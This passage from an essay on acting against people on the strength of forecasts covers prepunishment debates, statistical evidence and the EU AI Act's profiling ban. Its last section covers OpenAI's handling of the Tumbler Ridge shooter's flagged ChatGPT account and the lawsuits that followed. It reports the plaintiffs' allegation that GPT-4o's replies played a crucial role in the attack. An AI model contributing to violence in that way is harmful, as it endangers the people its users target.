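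The philosophers Derk Pereboom and Gregg Caruso deny that anyone has the kind of free will that could make them deserve punishment, so they would replace punishment with something closer to quarantine. A health authority can confine a carrier of an infectious disease without blaming him. Pereboom and Caruso argue that the state may likewise detain dangerous offenders to protect others, but should avoid harsh conditions and offer rehabilitation. Caruso places the idea within public health ethics, so he also considers the social conditions that lead to crime.

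Their model is meant to be more humane than retribution, but it could also permit more confinement, because a health authority doesn't wait for a carrier to infect someone. McCormick, in *Comments on Gregg Caruso's Rejecting Retributivism*, raises this worry about people with psychopathy. If danger justifies confinement, the state could apparently confine them as soon as it considers them a serious threat, and doctors often diagnose psychopathy at a very young age. She observes that this would conflict with the spirit of Caruso's approach. Its defenders can reply that forecasts of violence are rarely good enough and that gentler measures are nearly always available. These replies are good at present, but they rest on the first two premises, so they would weaken if prediction improved.

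A statistical forecast cannot satisfy the self-defence model by itself, because a probability is not something the target has done. But it can draw attention to conduct that does create liability. If a fraud score leads a bank to discover that a customer has been testing stolen card numbers with small purchases, the bank can justify a freeze by pointing to those purchases, which are an early part of the fraud. The score adds little to that justification. If the same score came from the customer's age, postcode and type of telephone, the bank would have no conduct to point to. Even an old conviction does not clearly help, since a past fraud is not a step in a future one.

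A forecast can satisfy the quarantine model, at least in principle, because quarantine does not depend on fault. Health authorities confine people who have been near an infected person, and many of them turn out to be healthy. But quarantine usually ends after a known period or a negative test, and no test can show that the furniture seller will not commit fraud. The bank would therefore have to set an end date. Its score covers only the coming days, so a freeze based on the score alone should lapse within days unless new evidence appears. The seller should be able to buy food in the meantime. Bank of America's freezes did not meet these conditions, and left some people without benefits for months.

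The bank would also owe compensation to every customer it freezes on a forecast alone, including those who would have gone on to commit fraud. The boy in McMahan's example would almost certainly have become a killer, but he still has a claim because he has not yet done anything, and the same reasoning applies to these customers. Without compensation, blameless people would pay for everyone else's protection, though compensating them all may sound absurd to a bank. If a freeze costs the customer $180, as in the earlier example, and none of the customers had taken any step towards fraud, the 10,890 freezes under the loose threshold would cost the bank nearly $2 million.

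### Punishment before the crime

Philosophers have tested how much timing matters by asking whether it could be right to punish someone for a crime he has not yet committed. The debate over "prepunishment" began with Christopher New's article "Time and Punishment" (1992). In New's story, which Futility Closet's *Speeding Indeed* (2025) retells, a driver called Algy radios a policeman called Ben to say that he will break the speed limit the next morning. He will pay the fine if Ben issues the ticket now, but will flee the country if Ben waits. Ben writes a ticket with the next day's date, cashes Algy's cheque, and Algy speeds as promised. New suggests that if Ben did nothing wrong, only a lack of knowledge prevents us from punishing people in advance. Philosophical Disquisitions (2012), a philosophy blog, uses the term temporal neutrality for the view that punishment is acceptable before a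 crime as well as after it, provided that we know or believe beyond reasonable doubt that the person will commit it.

Kaiserman argues in *What's Wrong with Prepunishment?* that objecting to Algy's punishment because he is still innocent assumes what it needs to prove. If "innocent" means only that Algy has not sped yet, the objection repeats that the punishment comes first without explaining why that matters. People sometimes seem to deserve things for what they are about to do. A soldier, for example, seems to deserve praise before he leaves on a suicide mission. In contract law, many legal systems let a customer sue before a delivery is missed if it is clear that the supplier will break the contract.

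Saul Smilansky replied to New in 1994 that punishing Algy before he speeds fails to respect him as a person, because it treats his choice as already made. Algy can still decide not to speed, and Smilansky calls this interval a "window of moral opportunity". New responded that if we know how Algy will choose, giving him the chance is an empty gesture. Kaiserman agrees with New. He adds that if an offender owned a time machine and could undo his crime, but was never going to, nobody would object to punishing him on that ground. He argues that an unused ability to avoid the crime should count no more before the crime than after it.

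New and Kaiserman have the stronger argument if the forecast amounts to knowledge. But Kaiserman grants that it can make sense to give someone the chance to remain innocent when, for all we know, she may change her mind. Any forecast a bank or court is likely to have leaves that possibility open. Smilansky's objection is in one way even stronger against a freeze than against prepunishment, because Algy can still slow down after paying the fine, while a customer whose account is frozen never gets the chance to show that she would have behaved honestly.

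Daniel Statman argued in 1997 that New's position leads further than New was willing to go. He suggested that the position makes sense if luck should not affect how much blame people deserve, since whether someone has had the opportunity to carry out a crime is partly luck. But whether a person has yet formed a criminal intention can also be luck. If bad character is enough for blame, the state could punish people who have not even thought of the crime. Statman connects this with a Talmudic discussion of punishing a child who has not yet sinned. Most people will see the conclusion as a reason to doubt New's position. It is also uncomfortably close to the logic of risk scoring, which can flag someone who has no criminal plan.

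Roy Sorensen objected in 2006 that knowing someone is guilty is not enough to convict him. On his theory, a crime can justify a guilty verdict only by causing it, as when a witness sees the crime and reports it to the court. Since causes come before their effects, a future crime can never justify one. Kaiserman thinks this is too strict. A court may surely use testimony that a defendant announced the day before a murder that she would kill the victim. The killing did not cause this testimony, but the announcement and the killing both came from her intention. Evidence of a future crime can be linked to the crime in the same way, as when Algy announces his plan. Even if Sorensen's theory fails, the reply to it supports a distinction like McMahan's, between evidence of what a person intends or is doing and evidence about people who resemble her.

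### Perfect forecasts and free choices

A perfect forecast may also seem to rule out blame. If Algy is certain to speed, perhaps he is not free to do otherwise and should not be punished at all. If he is free, perhaps nobody can know what he will do. Kaiserman answers that we can know something without ruling out every possibility of error. If Algy has sped on the same road every day for twenty years and considers it part of who he is, Ben can know that he will do it tomorrow without that prediction forcing him to, just as one can know that a friend will freely check her phone today.

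Smilansky reopened the matter in 2007 by arguing that compatibilists, who think people can be free even if earlier events determine everything they do, have no principled reason to reject prepunishment. His reason was that in a determined world the future crime is already settled. Ryan Lake (2010), in *Compatibilist Objections to Prepunishment*, replies that the problem is just as serious for libertarians, who believe free choices are not determined, and that both sides could use the same solution. If he is right, we can decide whether a bank may freeze an account without first settling the problem of free will.

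Kaiserman points out that Ben cannot know that Algy will speed while Ben is still considering whether to stop him. Prepunishment therefore makes sense only if the authorities cannot prevent the crime or have decided not to. Kaiserman thinks they must also be unable to punish the offender afterwards, so he expects the right conditions to be very rare. Pre-emptive action, by contrast, is meant to prevent the offence. If the bank stops the fraud by freezing the account, there is no fraud for the customer to answer for. The bank can know at most that she would have committed fraud if left alone. So even if New's argument is sound, it does not justify the bank in treating its customers as guilty.

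### What advance punishment does to incentives

Preston Greene's *The Consequentialist Problem with Prepunishment* (2021) argues that prepunishment would deter crime less well than ordinary punishment, though its supporters usually assume it would do as well. Greene imagines a company, MegaTech, that lets employees collect their own wages from a vault on Fridays. On Monday it predicts who would steal and fires them, and it never punishes anyone afterwards. An employee who reached the vault on Friday would know that she could no longer be punished, so she would have no selfish reason not to steal. The company foresees this on Monday and fires her. The policy makes no difference to people who would never steal, or to those who would steal despite any threat. But everyone who stays honest only out of fear of punishment is fired, even though they would have obeyed an ordinary law.

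Kaiserman reaches a more favourable conclusion by considering a system that punishes some people before the deed and others after it. Suppose that the police can catch 50% of murderers afterwards, could identify another 30% only beforehand, and will never catch the remaining 20%. If they punish only afterwards, a potential murderer faces a 50% chance of punishment. If they also punish the 30% in advance, the chance rises to 80%. A person with her finger on the trigger knows that she has not been punished, so she can rule herself out of that 30%. But the police will catch 50 of the remaining 70, so her chance of punishment is still 71%. Kaiserman concedes that the police could have the same effect on her by sending the 30% a letter instead of punishing them. The punishment itself makes a difference only to people at an earlier stage, such as those deciding whether to join a conspiracy.

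These results are compatible, because Greene's problem is most severe when advance punishment replaces the ordinary kind. His partial remedy is to wait until the person has taken a "substantial step" towards the crime. In his example, John would murder his former wife if he had a gun. If the authorities act only after he buys one, he can avoid punishment by not buying it. That choice would not protect him if they had already made their prediction. The same approach would suit a bank, because a customer can avoid an account freeze triggered by forwarding money she knows is stolen, but not one based on her postcode.

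### From a warning to detention

The four premises become harder to satisfy as the action becomes more severe. A warning is the easiest to justify, because it leaves the person free to choose and keeps Smilansky's window open. The fictional bank could tell the furniture seller that criminals often recruit people to pass on money, and ask whether she knows who is paying her. Even a modest probability would be enough to justify that. A police warning needs better grounds than a message from a bank, because a visit from an officer can frighten someone and show his neighbours that he is under suspicion, as Robert McDaniel's experience in Chicago suggests.

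A delay restricts the customer only briefly and gives the bank time to find out more. Holding one transfer for a few hours may be justified at a probability too low to justify closing the account. But the bank must look at the transfer before the delay ends, or the customer will have waited for nothing. Some delays also cause harm that can't be reversed, as when a landlord gives the flat to someone else who paid on time.

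Refusal is harder to classify. A shop that declines to sell on credit takes nothing that belongs to the customer, and people have no general right to a stranger's business. The customer's claim against refusal is therefore often weaker than her claim against losing money she already has, but it becomes much stronger when she has no alternative. If every bank buys its scores from the same vendor, one forecast can shut her out of banking altogether. Governments have even less freedom to refuse, because people often cannot get the permission they need from anyone else. A person on a no-fly list, for example, cannot get around it by choosing another airline.

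Freezing an account stops a customer from using her own money. The bank can justify this as self-defence if she has knowingly taken a step in the fraud, or as quarantine if the risk is high and the harm serious. A forecast alone can justify at most a quarantine, which requires a short time limit, money for necessities and compensation. If the bank cannot provide these, it should use a delay instead and accept some additional fraud. The argument for a freeze is stronger when it protects a particular victim, such as a pensioner whose savings arrived in the account an hour ago, because the bank has evidence of a wrong already in progress.

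Detention takes away nearly all of a person's choices, and nobody can give back the lost months. Many legal systems allow detention before the intended harm occurs when people have agreed or prepared to commit a crime, and McMahan notes that conspiracy laws still require wrongful conduct. His examples suggest there could be exceptions for someone who has done nothing, but they involve near-certainty, a threat to life and no gentler alternative. The COMPAS flag for violence falls far short of near-certainty.

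The names of these actions are only a rough guide to how much they harm people. A family with no savings may suffer more from a month without its benefits than from one member's night in a cell, and a series of short delays can amount to a refusal. An organisation that calls its action a "temporary hold" should have to justify how long it lasts and what it stops the person from doing.

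## Treating a forecast as proof

Any defence of acting early needs some evidence about the particular person. Kerr and Earle claim that pre-emptive prediction lets institutions do without it. They write that before governments used predictive algorithms to compile no-fly lists, even high-risk people could travel unless the government had good reason to believe they were committing an offence. Once such a list exists, they argue, "prediction simply replaces the need for proof", and an official can keep someone off a plane without showing that she has done anything.

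The US government has described its No Fly List as predictive. Schneier, in *No-Fly List Uses Predictive Assessments*, quotes a May 2015 filing in which the Justice Department told a federal court in Oregon that identifying possible threats to aviation is "a predictive judgment intended to prevent future acts of terrorism". The American Civil Liberties Union, in *The Government's 'Predictive Judgments' Land Innocent Travelers on the No Fly List*, alleges that innocent people end up on the list and have no meaningful way to get off it. The government and its critics agree that the list depends on predictions but disagree about whether those predictions are good enough. The department's statement doesn't imply that software chooses the names, since an official with a paper file can also make predictions. Kerr and Earle's worry about proof would apply to that official too.

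### Verdicts and precautions

Kerr and Earle's argument starts from the presumption of innocence. Lawyers usually treat it as part of due process, a group of rights that includes an impartial hearing, a chance to question the accusers, a lawyer and published reasons. Kerr and Earle think these rights rest on a broader moral claim that an institution should not assume damaging things about someone without evidence it has tested in her presence and with her participation. If the institution makes a forecast from data she has never seen, she can't correct the data or dispute the assumption, and she may not know that the assumption exists. Kerr and Earle want the people affected by such forecasting to be able to examine and contest it, though they don't conclude that all of it must stop.

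An obvious reply is that the presumption of innocence forbids courts to convict without proof, but doesn't forbid others to take precautions against a possible danger. Police arrest suspects before any court has convicted them, and airport staff search the bags of passengers nobody suspects. The fictional bank could say that it froze the furniture seller's account because of a risk and never called her a criminal.

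American law largely accepts this reply. Daskal (2014), in *Pre-Crime Restraints*, examines terrorism-related financial sanctions, the No Fly List and restrictions on where sex offenders may live and work. The protections of criminal procedure don't apply to these measures because they are preventive rather than punitive, and courts rarely find that they infringe a core liberty because they don't physically confine anyone. Daskal objects that they have spread with "negligible procedural protections". In a 2015 article excerpted in *Big Data and Small Data* (2016), the legal scholar Margaret Hu similarly argues that the databases governments use to decide who can work, vote or fly make people administratively "guilty until proven innocent".

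The reply is correct about verdicts, but it isn't enough to justify what the bank or the government does. An arrest is also a precaution, yet police still need grounds for suspecting the person they arrest. They can act on less than proof because an arrest is short and a court soon examines the grounds for it. Someone on a no-fly list may never get such a hearing, so the weaker standard can keep her from flying for years. Calling a measure a precaution can justify acting on weaker evidence for a limited time, but the evidence still has to be about the person affected. Philosophers and lawyers have argued for decades about whether a statistic can meet that condition.

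### The gatecrasher

*The Incompatibility of Due Process and Naked Statistical Evidence* (2015) quotes a puzzle from the philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen. At a rodeo, 1,000 people are in the seats but only 499 paid, and nobody issued tickets. Suppose the organisers sue one spectator. A civil claim usually succeeds if it is more likely true than not, and there is a 50.1% chance that this spectator didn't pay. By the same reasoning, the organisers could win against everyone in the seats, including the 499 who paid.

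*Statistical Evidence, Sensitivity, and the Legal Value of Knowledge* (Enoch, Spectre and Fisher, 2012) uses a more extreme version. Of 1,000 people in a stadium, only 10 bought tickets, and the organisers sue one of the 1,000, John, using only those figures as evidence. The probability that he is a gatecrasher is 99%, far above the 38% precision of the fictional bank's strict threshold. Most people still feel that a court should not find against him, although they would accept a video recording that was wrong just as often. Both kinds of evidence would lead to the same number of mistakes, so accuracy can't explain the difference.

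Few philosophers think the feeling is mistaken. Ross calls it "heretical" in recent philosophy to defend liability in a similar case, where the only evidence against a bus company is its share of the buses in town. Most philosophers look for something that the video has and the head count lacks.

Thomson (1986), in *Liability and Individualized Evidence*, suggests that the missing element is a causal connection. In her example, a taxi weaving across the road forces Mrs Smith to swerve, and she crashes into a parked car. She could not see the taxi's colour, but Red Cab ran six out of ten of the taxis in town that night. This makes it 60% likely that the taxi was Red Cab's, but the company's share of the taxis neither caused the accident nor resulted from it. Thomson describes three kinds of evidence that would have the right connection:

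- A witness says the taxi looked red. The taxi's being red would explain why it looked that way to him.
- Red Cab gave its drivers a party that evening, and it turned into a drunken brawl. The party would explain how one of its drivers came to cause an accident.
- Shortly afterwards, a red taxi hit a parked car four blocks away, and its driver seemed drunk. His drunkenness would explain both crashes.

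Thomson's concern is that a belief based only on odds is right only by luck. Someone who knows only that a friend holds 5 of the 100 tickets in a lottery can be 95% sure that the friend will lose, but does not know it. Thomson sympathises with the view that it is unjust to impose liability on that basis. Before convicting, a jury should believe that it has facts which guarantee the defendant's guilt, and it should be surer of this when a wrongful conviction would be much worse than a wrongful acquittal. Thomson does accept statistics that point to a cause. If an employer's workforce differs sharply in race from the local population, the figures suggest an intention to discriminate, which would also explain why the employer rejected a particular applicant. She does not claim that causal evidence is always more reliable, since witnesses are often wrong.

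Enoch and colleagues propose a different test, which they call sensitivity. A finding against John is sensitive if the court would probably not have made it had he bought a ticket. A finding based on a video passes because a reliable camera would have shown him paying if he had, but one based on the head count fails because the count would have been almost the same whatever John did. "The counterfactual test" is a less confusing name here, because "sensitivity" can also mean the share of fraudsters that a bank's model catches.

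It is less obvious why a court should care whether its findings pass the test. Enoch and colleagues ask readers to choose a legal system for their children to live under. One system convicts only when the court knows the defendant is guilty, while the other doesn't meet that standard but convicts fewer innocent people. They think any sensible parent would choose the second, and that preferring the first would be a kind of fetishism about knowledge.

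They defend the test by its effect on behaviour instead, adapting an argument that the legal scholar Chris Sanchirico made about evidence of bad character. John is outside the stadium, deciding whether to pay. If courts rely on head counts, buying a ticket will barely change his chance of losing in court, so he has no legal reason to buy one. A video gives him a reason, because it will show whether he paid. The law should therefore distrust the head count even though it is accurate.

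*Sensitivity, Causality, and Statistical Evidence in Courts of Law* (2015) offers counterexamples to both accounts and argues that they implausibly imply that a court is always at fault when it convicts an innocent person. This objection would be serious if the tests were strict conditions for every fair verdict, but Thomson requires only that the jury be sure enough that it has a guarantee, and a jury can be reasonably sure and still be wrong. Enoch and colleagues accept that a bad witness can mislead a court. They object to statistics on the ground that even good statistics fail the test.

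### A score made from her own records

The fictional bank's score uses the customer's own payments, but it may still have the gatecrasher problem, because data about one person can have the same weakness as a head count. Suppose John has gatecrashed 99 of his last 100 matches. That record is about him, but it would be the same whether or not he bought a ticket today. Enoch and colleagues note that character evidence may be a kind of statistic about a single person.

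Thomson's account can apply to a forecast, but one kind of evidence will be missing. A future fraud can't have left any traces, so the bank can't have evidence like that of the witness who saw a red taxi. It needs data about something that would help cause the fraud, or about other effects of a shared cause. If criminals have recruited a customer to move stolen money, the recruitment would explain both tonight's payments and the fraud to come. The furniture seller's five payments are therefore the right kind of evidence, but they are weak, because moving house explains them just as well. Her postcode is the right kind only if the bank can explain how living there leads people to commit fraud.

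The counterfactual test gives similar results. For a customer who really is about to commit fraud, the test is whether her score would have been low if she were honest. If the score is high because of payments from her criminal contacts, an honest version of her would not have received them, and the bank would have left her account open. If it is high because of her age, address and type of telephone, the bank would have frozen the account anyway. A bank with a low false-positive rate can still fail the test, because it could freeze the accounts of only 1% of its honest customers but choose that 1% by where they live.

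Most real scores mix both kinds of data, so whether a behavioural score is evidence about a person depends on which inputs took her past the threshold, and the bank may not know which ones did. The argument from incentives also requires that a customer can tell which payments look suspicious, because otherwise she can't avoid a freeze even when it depends on her own payments. The furniture seller didn't know that selling a sofa could look suspicious.

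Enoch and colleagues limit their argument in a way that helps the bank. They suggest that relying on statistics may not be suspect at all when the decision is how to allocate resources or what precautions to take. An employee could reasonably use a crude score to decide which accounts to look at first. But the argument applies again when the precaution harms the customer as much as a penalty would, because she then has the same interest as John in being able to avoid it by behaving well.

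A forecast also differs from a lawsuit in its starting point. *Statistical Evidence and the Problem of Specification* (2021) points out that real litigation does not begin by picking a defendant and then asking whether he has done something or other, though the gatecrasher case appears to. A risk score does begin with a person, and the deed it predicts has no date, victim or amount, so the prediction is very hard to rebut. A robbery suspect can show that he was in another city that night, but the furniture seller can't offer an alibi for a fraud that might happen at any time this week.

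### Which group she belongs to

Every statistic describes a group, and each person belongs to many groups with different rates, which is known as the reference-class problem. Suppose that 0.1% of all the bank's customers will commit fraud this week. Among those who receive money from five strangers in one evening and send most of it on, the figure is 12%. Among those who have also just changed their address, it is 1%. The furniture seller belongs to all three groups. With a cut-off of 10%, the bank will freeze her account if its model leaves out changes of address, but not if the model includes them. Both models can be perfectly calibrated, because each gives the correct rate for the group it uses.

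The bank can't simply choose the narrowest group, even though that would take the most information into account. It could go on adding details, such as her age, the day of the week and the price of the sofa, until the group contained nobody but her. It would then have no past cases from which to calculate a rate. The bank has to stop before that point, and it can't work out where from the data alone. Someone has to judge which facts matter, either directly or through their choice of method.

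Enoch and colleagues set this problem aside because it affects witnesses too. A witness who is right 70% of the time may do much better in daylight and much worse at a distance, so her reliability also depends on which group of cases one chooses. The problem is therefore no reason to reject statistics altogether. In court, however, a lawyer can ask the witness how dark it was. The furniture seller could tell the bank that she is moving house, which would lower her risk from 12% to 1%, but only if somebody asked her before the freeze. People often know the fact that puts them in a different group, which is a practical reason for the participation that Kerr and Earle demand.

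### Where European law draws the line

The European Union's AI Act (2024) bans one way of treating a forecast as proof. Since February 2025, Article 5(1)(d) has prohibited the sale or use of AI systems that assess or predict the risk that a person will commit a criminal offence based solely on profiling them or assessing their personality traits and characteristics. Profiling means the automated use of personal data to evaluate someone, for example their reliability, behaviour or movements. In a recital, an explanatory passage at the start of the Act, legislators cite the presumption of innocence and call for judging people on their actual behaviour. The ban thus gives the presumption some force before any trial, as Kerr and Earle would want.

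The article exempts systems that support a human assessment of whether someone is involved in criminal activity, if that assessment already rests on objective and verifiable facts directly linked to the activity. This is close to Thomson's distinction. A detective who has found stolen card numbers on a suspect's computer may use software to help analyse the case, but may not use it to identify a suspect from a profile alone. The recital also excludes from the ban some tools that do not profile individuals, such as those that search suspicious transactions for fraud by companies, or use known trafficking routes to help customs officers find drugs. The wording does not cover forecasts about places, like those Geolitica sold, because they do not concern a particular person.

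Because the ban uses the word "solely", a police force that combined a profile with one weak piece of further information could argue that the ban no longer applied. The article doesn't specify how much further information would be enough. The recital's example of fraud detection concerns companies, so it doesn't settle whether a bank may score an individual like the furniture seller.

The Court of Justice of the European Union, the EU's highest court, had already considered how far a state may act on profiles of travellers. Its *Judgment of the Court in Case C-817/19* (2022), known as *Ligue des droits humains* after the Belgian human rights group that brought the case, concerned a 2016 directive on passenger name records, the data travellers give airlines when they book. Under the directive, a government unit automatically compares the records of everyone flying into or out of the EU with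 databases of wanted people and objects, and with "pre-determined criteria" that describe suspicious patterns. Verfassungsblog (2023), a blog on constitutional law, quotes the European Commission as saying that these criteria serve to find people involved in crime whom the authorities don't yet know. Thönnes (2021) notes that the directive itself requires little of the criteria. They must be "targeted, proportionate and specific", and they may not use characteristics such as race, religion or political opinions.

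The Court of Justice of the European Union upheld the directive but interpreted it narrowly. The criteria must single out people whom the authorities might reasonably suspect of terrorism or serious crime, and must take account of evidence in a traveller's favour as well as evidence against her. The unit may not use self-learning systems that can change the criteria or their weights without human intervention or review. This wording doesn't clearly exclude a model that engineers train once and then leave unchanged. But the Court also held that the person concerned must be able to understand how the criteria and the programs work, so that she can decide whether to go to court. That condition would be hard to meet with an opaque model, even one that never changed.

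The Court noted a "fairly substantial number" of false alarms in 2018 and 2019, and concluded that the system's suitability depends essentially on a second step, in which staff check each match individually by non-automated means. Member states must give those staff clear rules and objective criteria for deciding whether a match concerns someone who may be involved in crime. If the authorities then take a decision against the traveller and she challenges it, both she and the court hearing the case must be able to examine all the grounds and evidence, including the criteria and the programs, although her access can be limited if state security is at risk.

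These rules allow the authorities to do more as their evidence about the traveller improves. An automated match justifies only a closer look. To examine her records again after the journey, the authorities need new circumstances and objective evidence, and usually the prior approval of a court or an independent body. The Court also rejected keeping every passenger's data for five years. After six months, the state may keep a traveller's records only if objective evidence connects her with a risk of terrorism or serious crime. Under the same approach, the fictional bank could use the score to refer the furniture seller's account to an employee, who would need evidence beyond the score to freeze it.

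Campaigners wanted the Court to go further. EDRi, a European network of digital rights groups, regretted in *Mass surveillance of external travellers may go on, says EU’s highest court* (2022) that the directive survived at all. *A Directive altered beyond recognition* also criticises indiscriminate surveillance, and adds that some of the Court's new limits have no basis in the directive's text.

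The most damaging criticism concerns base rates. Verfassungsblog observes that the Court never specified how many false alarms would make the system disproportionate. It also did not address the difficulty of finding a very small number of offenders among hundreds of millions of passengers a year, although this was raised at the hearing. Suppose that one passenger in a million is a terrorist or serious offender, and that the criteria catch 90% of them while wrongly flagging only 0.1% of everyone else. Among 100 million passengers, the system would flag 90 offenders and about 100,000 innocent people. Staff checking the matches would have to clear more than 1,100 travellers for every offender they found.

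## When a company is blamed for not acting: chatbot warnings of violence

When staff check automated matches, they will sometimes clear a person who goes on to kill, and people will ask why nobody acted. OpenAI, which makes the chatbot ChatGPT, has faced this question since February 2026, when Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI had shut down her account about eight months earlier but had not told the police.

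### From an automated flag to a ban

O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, described the company's decision in a letter to Canada's AI minister on 26 February. An automated system detected the account in June 2025, and staff then reviewed whether the user had broken OpenAI's rules and whether to refer her to the police. OpenAI found a violation and banned the account. It did not contact the police because it "did not identify credible and imminent planning", which its threshold for a referral required.

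The ban was a weak precaution. It closed one account, which also stopped OpenAI from monitoring what she wrote there, but did nothing about any danger she posed. She also used a second account. OpenAI has a system for spotting banned users who return, but O'Leary wrote that the company found this account only after the shooter's name became public, and then gave it to the police.

On 10 February 2026, Van Rootselaar, who was 18, killed her mother and brother at home. She then killed five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school before shooting herself (Chiang, 2026, *OpenAI faces 30 new lawsuits from witnesses to mass shooting*). About two dozen other people were injured.

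OpenAI's threshold for referring users to the police resembled the imminence standard that lawyers apply to first strikes. That standard is demanding for a referral, because the police can investigate before they restrain anyone. But OpenAI doesn't control what the police do next, and a referral could bring armed officers to the home of someone who was writing a crime novel.

### What the lawsuits allege and what no court has decided

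The plaintiffs describe the events of June 2025 differently. One complaint, on behalf of a 12-year-old girl whom the shooter gravely injured, alleges that OpenAI's system flagged the shooter's account for "gun violence activity and planning". It claims that a safety team then urged managers to notify the authorities, but that the company's leaders chose only to deactivate the account (Michigan Public, 2026). The suits also allege that GPT-4o, the model the shooter was using, played a crucial role in the attack, and that OpenAI failed to act when the shooter opened the second account.

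OpenAI says it concluded that the case did not meet its threshold. This doesn't fully settle the disagreement, because reviewers could have recommended a referral before the company decided against one. Engadget's *OpenAI adds stricter limits for teens asking about firearms* reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has publicly apologised for not alerting the police. The apology is not an admission that the law required a call.

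Victims' families already had seven suits before a federal court in Northern California when lawyers announced 30 more in early September, for plaintiffs including school staff and students. British Columbia's premier, David Eby, blamed OpenAI for walking away from mediation, according to The Canadian Press' *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (2026). The province also sued later that month. It wants OpenAI to help pay for a new school and mental health care and to release the chat logs, the French article *OpenAI annonce des restrictions plus strictes sur les informations liées aux armes* reports.

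On 18 November, OpenAI and Altman asked Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley to dismiss all 41 suits then before her. Infobae's *OpenAI pidió a un juez que desestime 41 demandas por el tiroteo* (2026) summarises their arguments. They argue that the First Amendment's guarantee of free speech protects chatbot conversations, and that they had no duty to tell the police. They also argue that the law on defective products does not cover ChatGPT because it is a "dynamic" online service. They say that the shooter's use fell from about 30 messages a day between January and October 2025 to about three a day from November, and that none of the shooter's more than 10,000 messages mentioned the school.

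On a motion to dismiss, a court generally decides whether the law would give the plaintiffs a remedy if their allegations were true, so even if OpenAI wins, the ruling may not settle what its employees concluded in June 2025. As of early December 2026, no court had decided whether OpenAI owed the victims a duty, whether it breached one, or whether calling the police would have prevented the attack. OpenAI has also asked to move the case to British Columbia, and Corley is due to hear that request on 17 December.

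Most of the evidence that could resolve the factual dispute is not public. OpenAI wants the court to keep the full chat history sealed because publication could harm the police investigation. The province and the school district reply that this would hide more than 29,000 messages, and they propose redacting only the sensitive parts. British Columbia's privacy commissioner has also had trouble getting information. According to The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026), the commissioner's office first asked OpenAI about its policies and its dealings with the shooter in February, opened an investigation in June and ordered the company to produce documents in September. OpenAI has asked a court to review that order. It may have good legal grounds, but the commissioner cannot judge its conduct until it answers.

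### A lower threshold and 200 referrals

OpenAI has since made it easier for a conversation to qualify for a referral. O'Leary wrote that a user who poses a risk of imminent violence can now meet the criteria without discussing a target, a method and a time. Mental health and behavioural experts help assess difficult cases. She added that the company would report the account it banned in June 2025 under the new rules. She dated the work with experts on the criteria to "several months" before her letter, so at least part of the change seems to have begun before the attack. After the attack, OpenAI promised to strengthen the criteria further, set up direct contacts with Canadian police and periodically review its automated detection thresholds.

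In a post of 30 October 2026, *Community safety report and new protections for teens*, OpenAI stated that it "made over 200 law enforcement referrals" in the third quarter. The figure is self-reported, and Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says It Made Over 200 Law Enforcement Referrals in Q3 2026* (2026) notes that the post gives no breakdown by place or outcome and no number for an earlier quarter. O'Leary put ChatGPT's users in the hundreds of millions, so 200 referrals is roughly one for every million users, or fewer. OpenAI is evidently not reporting everyone who writes about violence, but the total can't show whether it is reporting the right people. The post links to two news stories about useful referrals, but these can't show it either, since a company can choose which cases to mention.

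Judging the policy would take several more figures:

- How many accounts the software flagged, how many of those staff reviewed, and how many OpenAI banned without telling the police.
- How many referrals led the police to a weapon, a plan or an arrest, and how many they closed as groundless.
- What happened to the people in the groundless cases, which could range from a telephone call to a search or a night in hospital.
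- How many people whom OpenAI reviewed but did not refer later committed serious violence.
- The same numbers for the period before the threshold changed.

OpenAI can't supply all of these alone, because the police know how each referral ended and would have to report back. The company plans to publish its first Community Safety Report in early 2027 and update it every six months. It has promised anonymised examples and "relevant data", which may or may not include false alarms.

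The October post also announced actions that need no referral. If a conversation shows signs that someone is fixating on violence, ChatGPT will be able to end it automatically, and OpenAI may temporarily pause the account after several such endings. OpenAI is also working to limit information that could be misused for users it predicts are under 18, even if nothing in their chats suggests violent intent. Losing a chat is much less harmful than a police visit, so a lower threshold makes sense. But OpenAI has not defined the warning signs, so users may not know what to avoid.

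### *Tarasoff* and the duty to warn

American law does not usually require people to protect strangers from someone else's violence. The best-known exception comes from the California Supreme Court's 1976 decision in *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California*. In 1969 Prosenjit Poddar, a patient at a university hospital in Berkeley, told his psychologist that he intended to kill a woman whom the psychologist could readily identify as Tatiana Tarasoff. The psychologist alerted the campus police, who briefly detained Poddar but released him because he seemed rational. Nobody warned Tarasoff or her parents, and Poddar killed her about two months later.

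The court held that when a therapist determines, or by the standards of his profession should have determined, that a patient poses a serious danger of violence to someone else, he has a duty to use reasonable care to protect the intended victim. Depending on the case, that could mean warning the victim, calling the police or taking other steps, so the name "duty to warn" describes only part of it. California later narrowed therapists' liability by statute, generally to cases where the patient has communicated a serious threat against a reasonably identifiable victim.

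On 29 October, Mark Stacey, whose wife died in the Tumbler Ridge attack, invoked a duty to protect others. OpenAI's lawyers reply that neither the company nor ChatGPT is a "licensed psychotherapist" under California law. Even if the court treated OpenAI like a therapist, the plaintiffs might struggle to show that the victims were identifiable, particularly if no message mentioned the school.

The case for extending the duty to chatbot companies begins with the reason for imposing it on therapists, who can learn of a danger that the victim cannot discover. OpenAI's staff had reviewed Van Rootselaar's account, which the people at the school could not see. Some users also confide in chatbots much as they would in a therapist, and making a telephone call is a small burden compared with the loss of a life. Privacy is a weaker objection here than it would be against a company that never looked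 at conversations. OpenAI's (2026) policy on government requests for user data already allows it to disclose data without legal process if it believes in good faith that someone is in danger of death or serious injury.

Opponents can point out that a therapist can ask a patient what he means and has training and professional standards for assessing danger, while an OpenAI reviewer reads the words of a stranger who may be joking, writing fiction or researching a crime. Because so few of ChatGPT's users will ever kill anyone, even a very good detection system could mostly report harmless people. Justice William Clark warned in his *Tarasoff* dissent that patients who feared disclosure would avoid treatment or hold back, and that more violence could result. ChatGPT's users might likewise stop describing violent thoughts, or move to a chatbot whose maker does not monitor them.

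OpenAI's free-speech argument applies most directly to the claim that GPT-4o's replies contributed to the attack. It applies less clearly to the claim that staff should have called the police, because that claim concerns the company's failure to act on a warning. Miller (2026) noted in *US suits against OpenAI over Canada mass shooting face First Amendment hurdle* that the cases could let American courts decide definitively whether the Constitution protects chatbot conversations.

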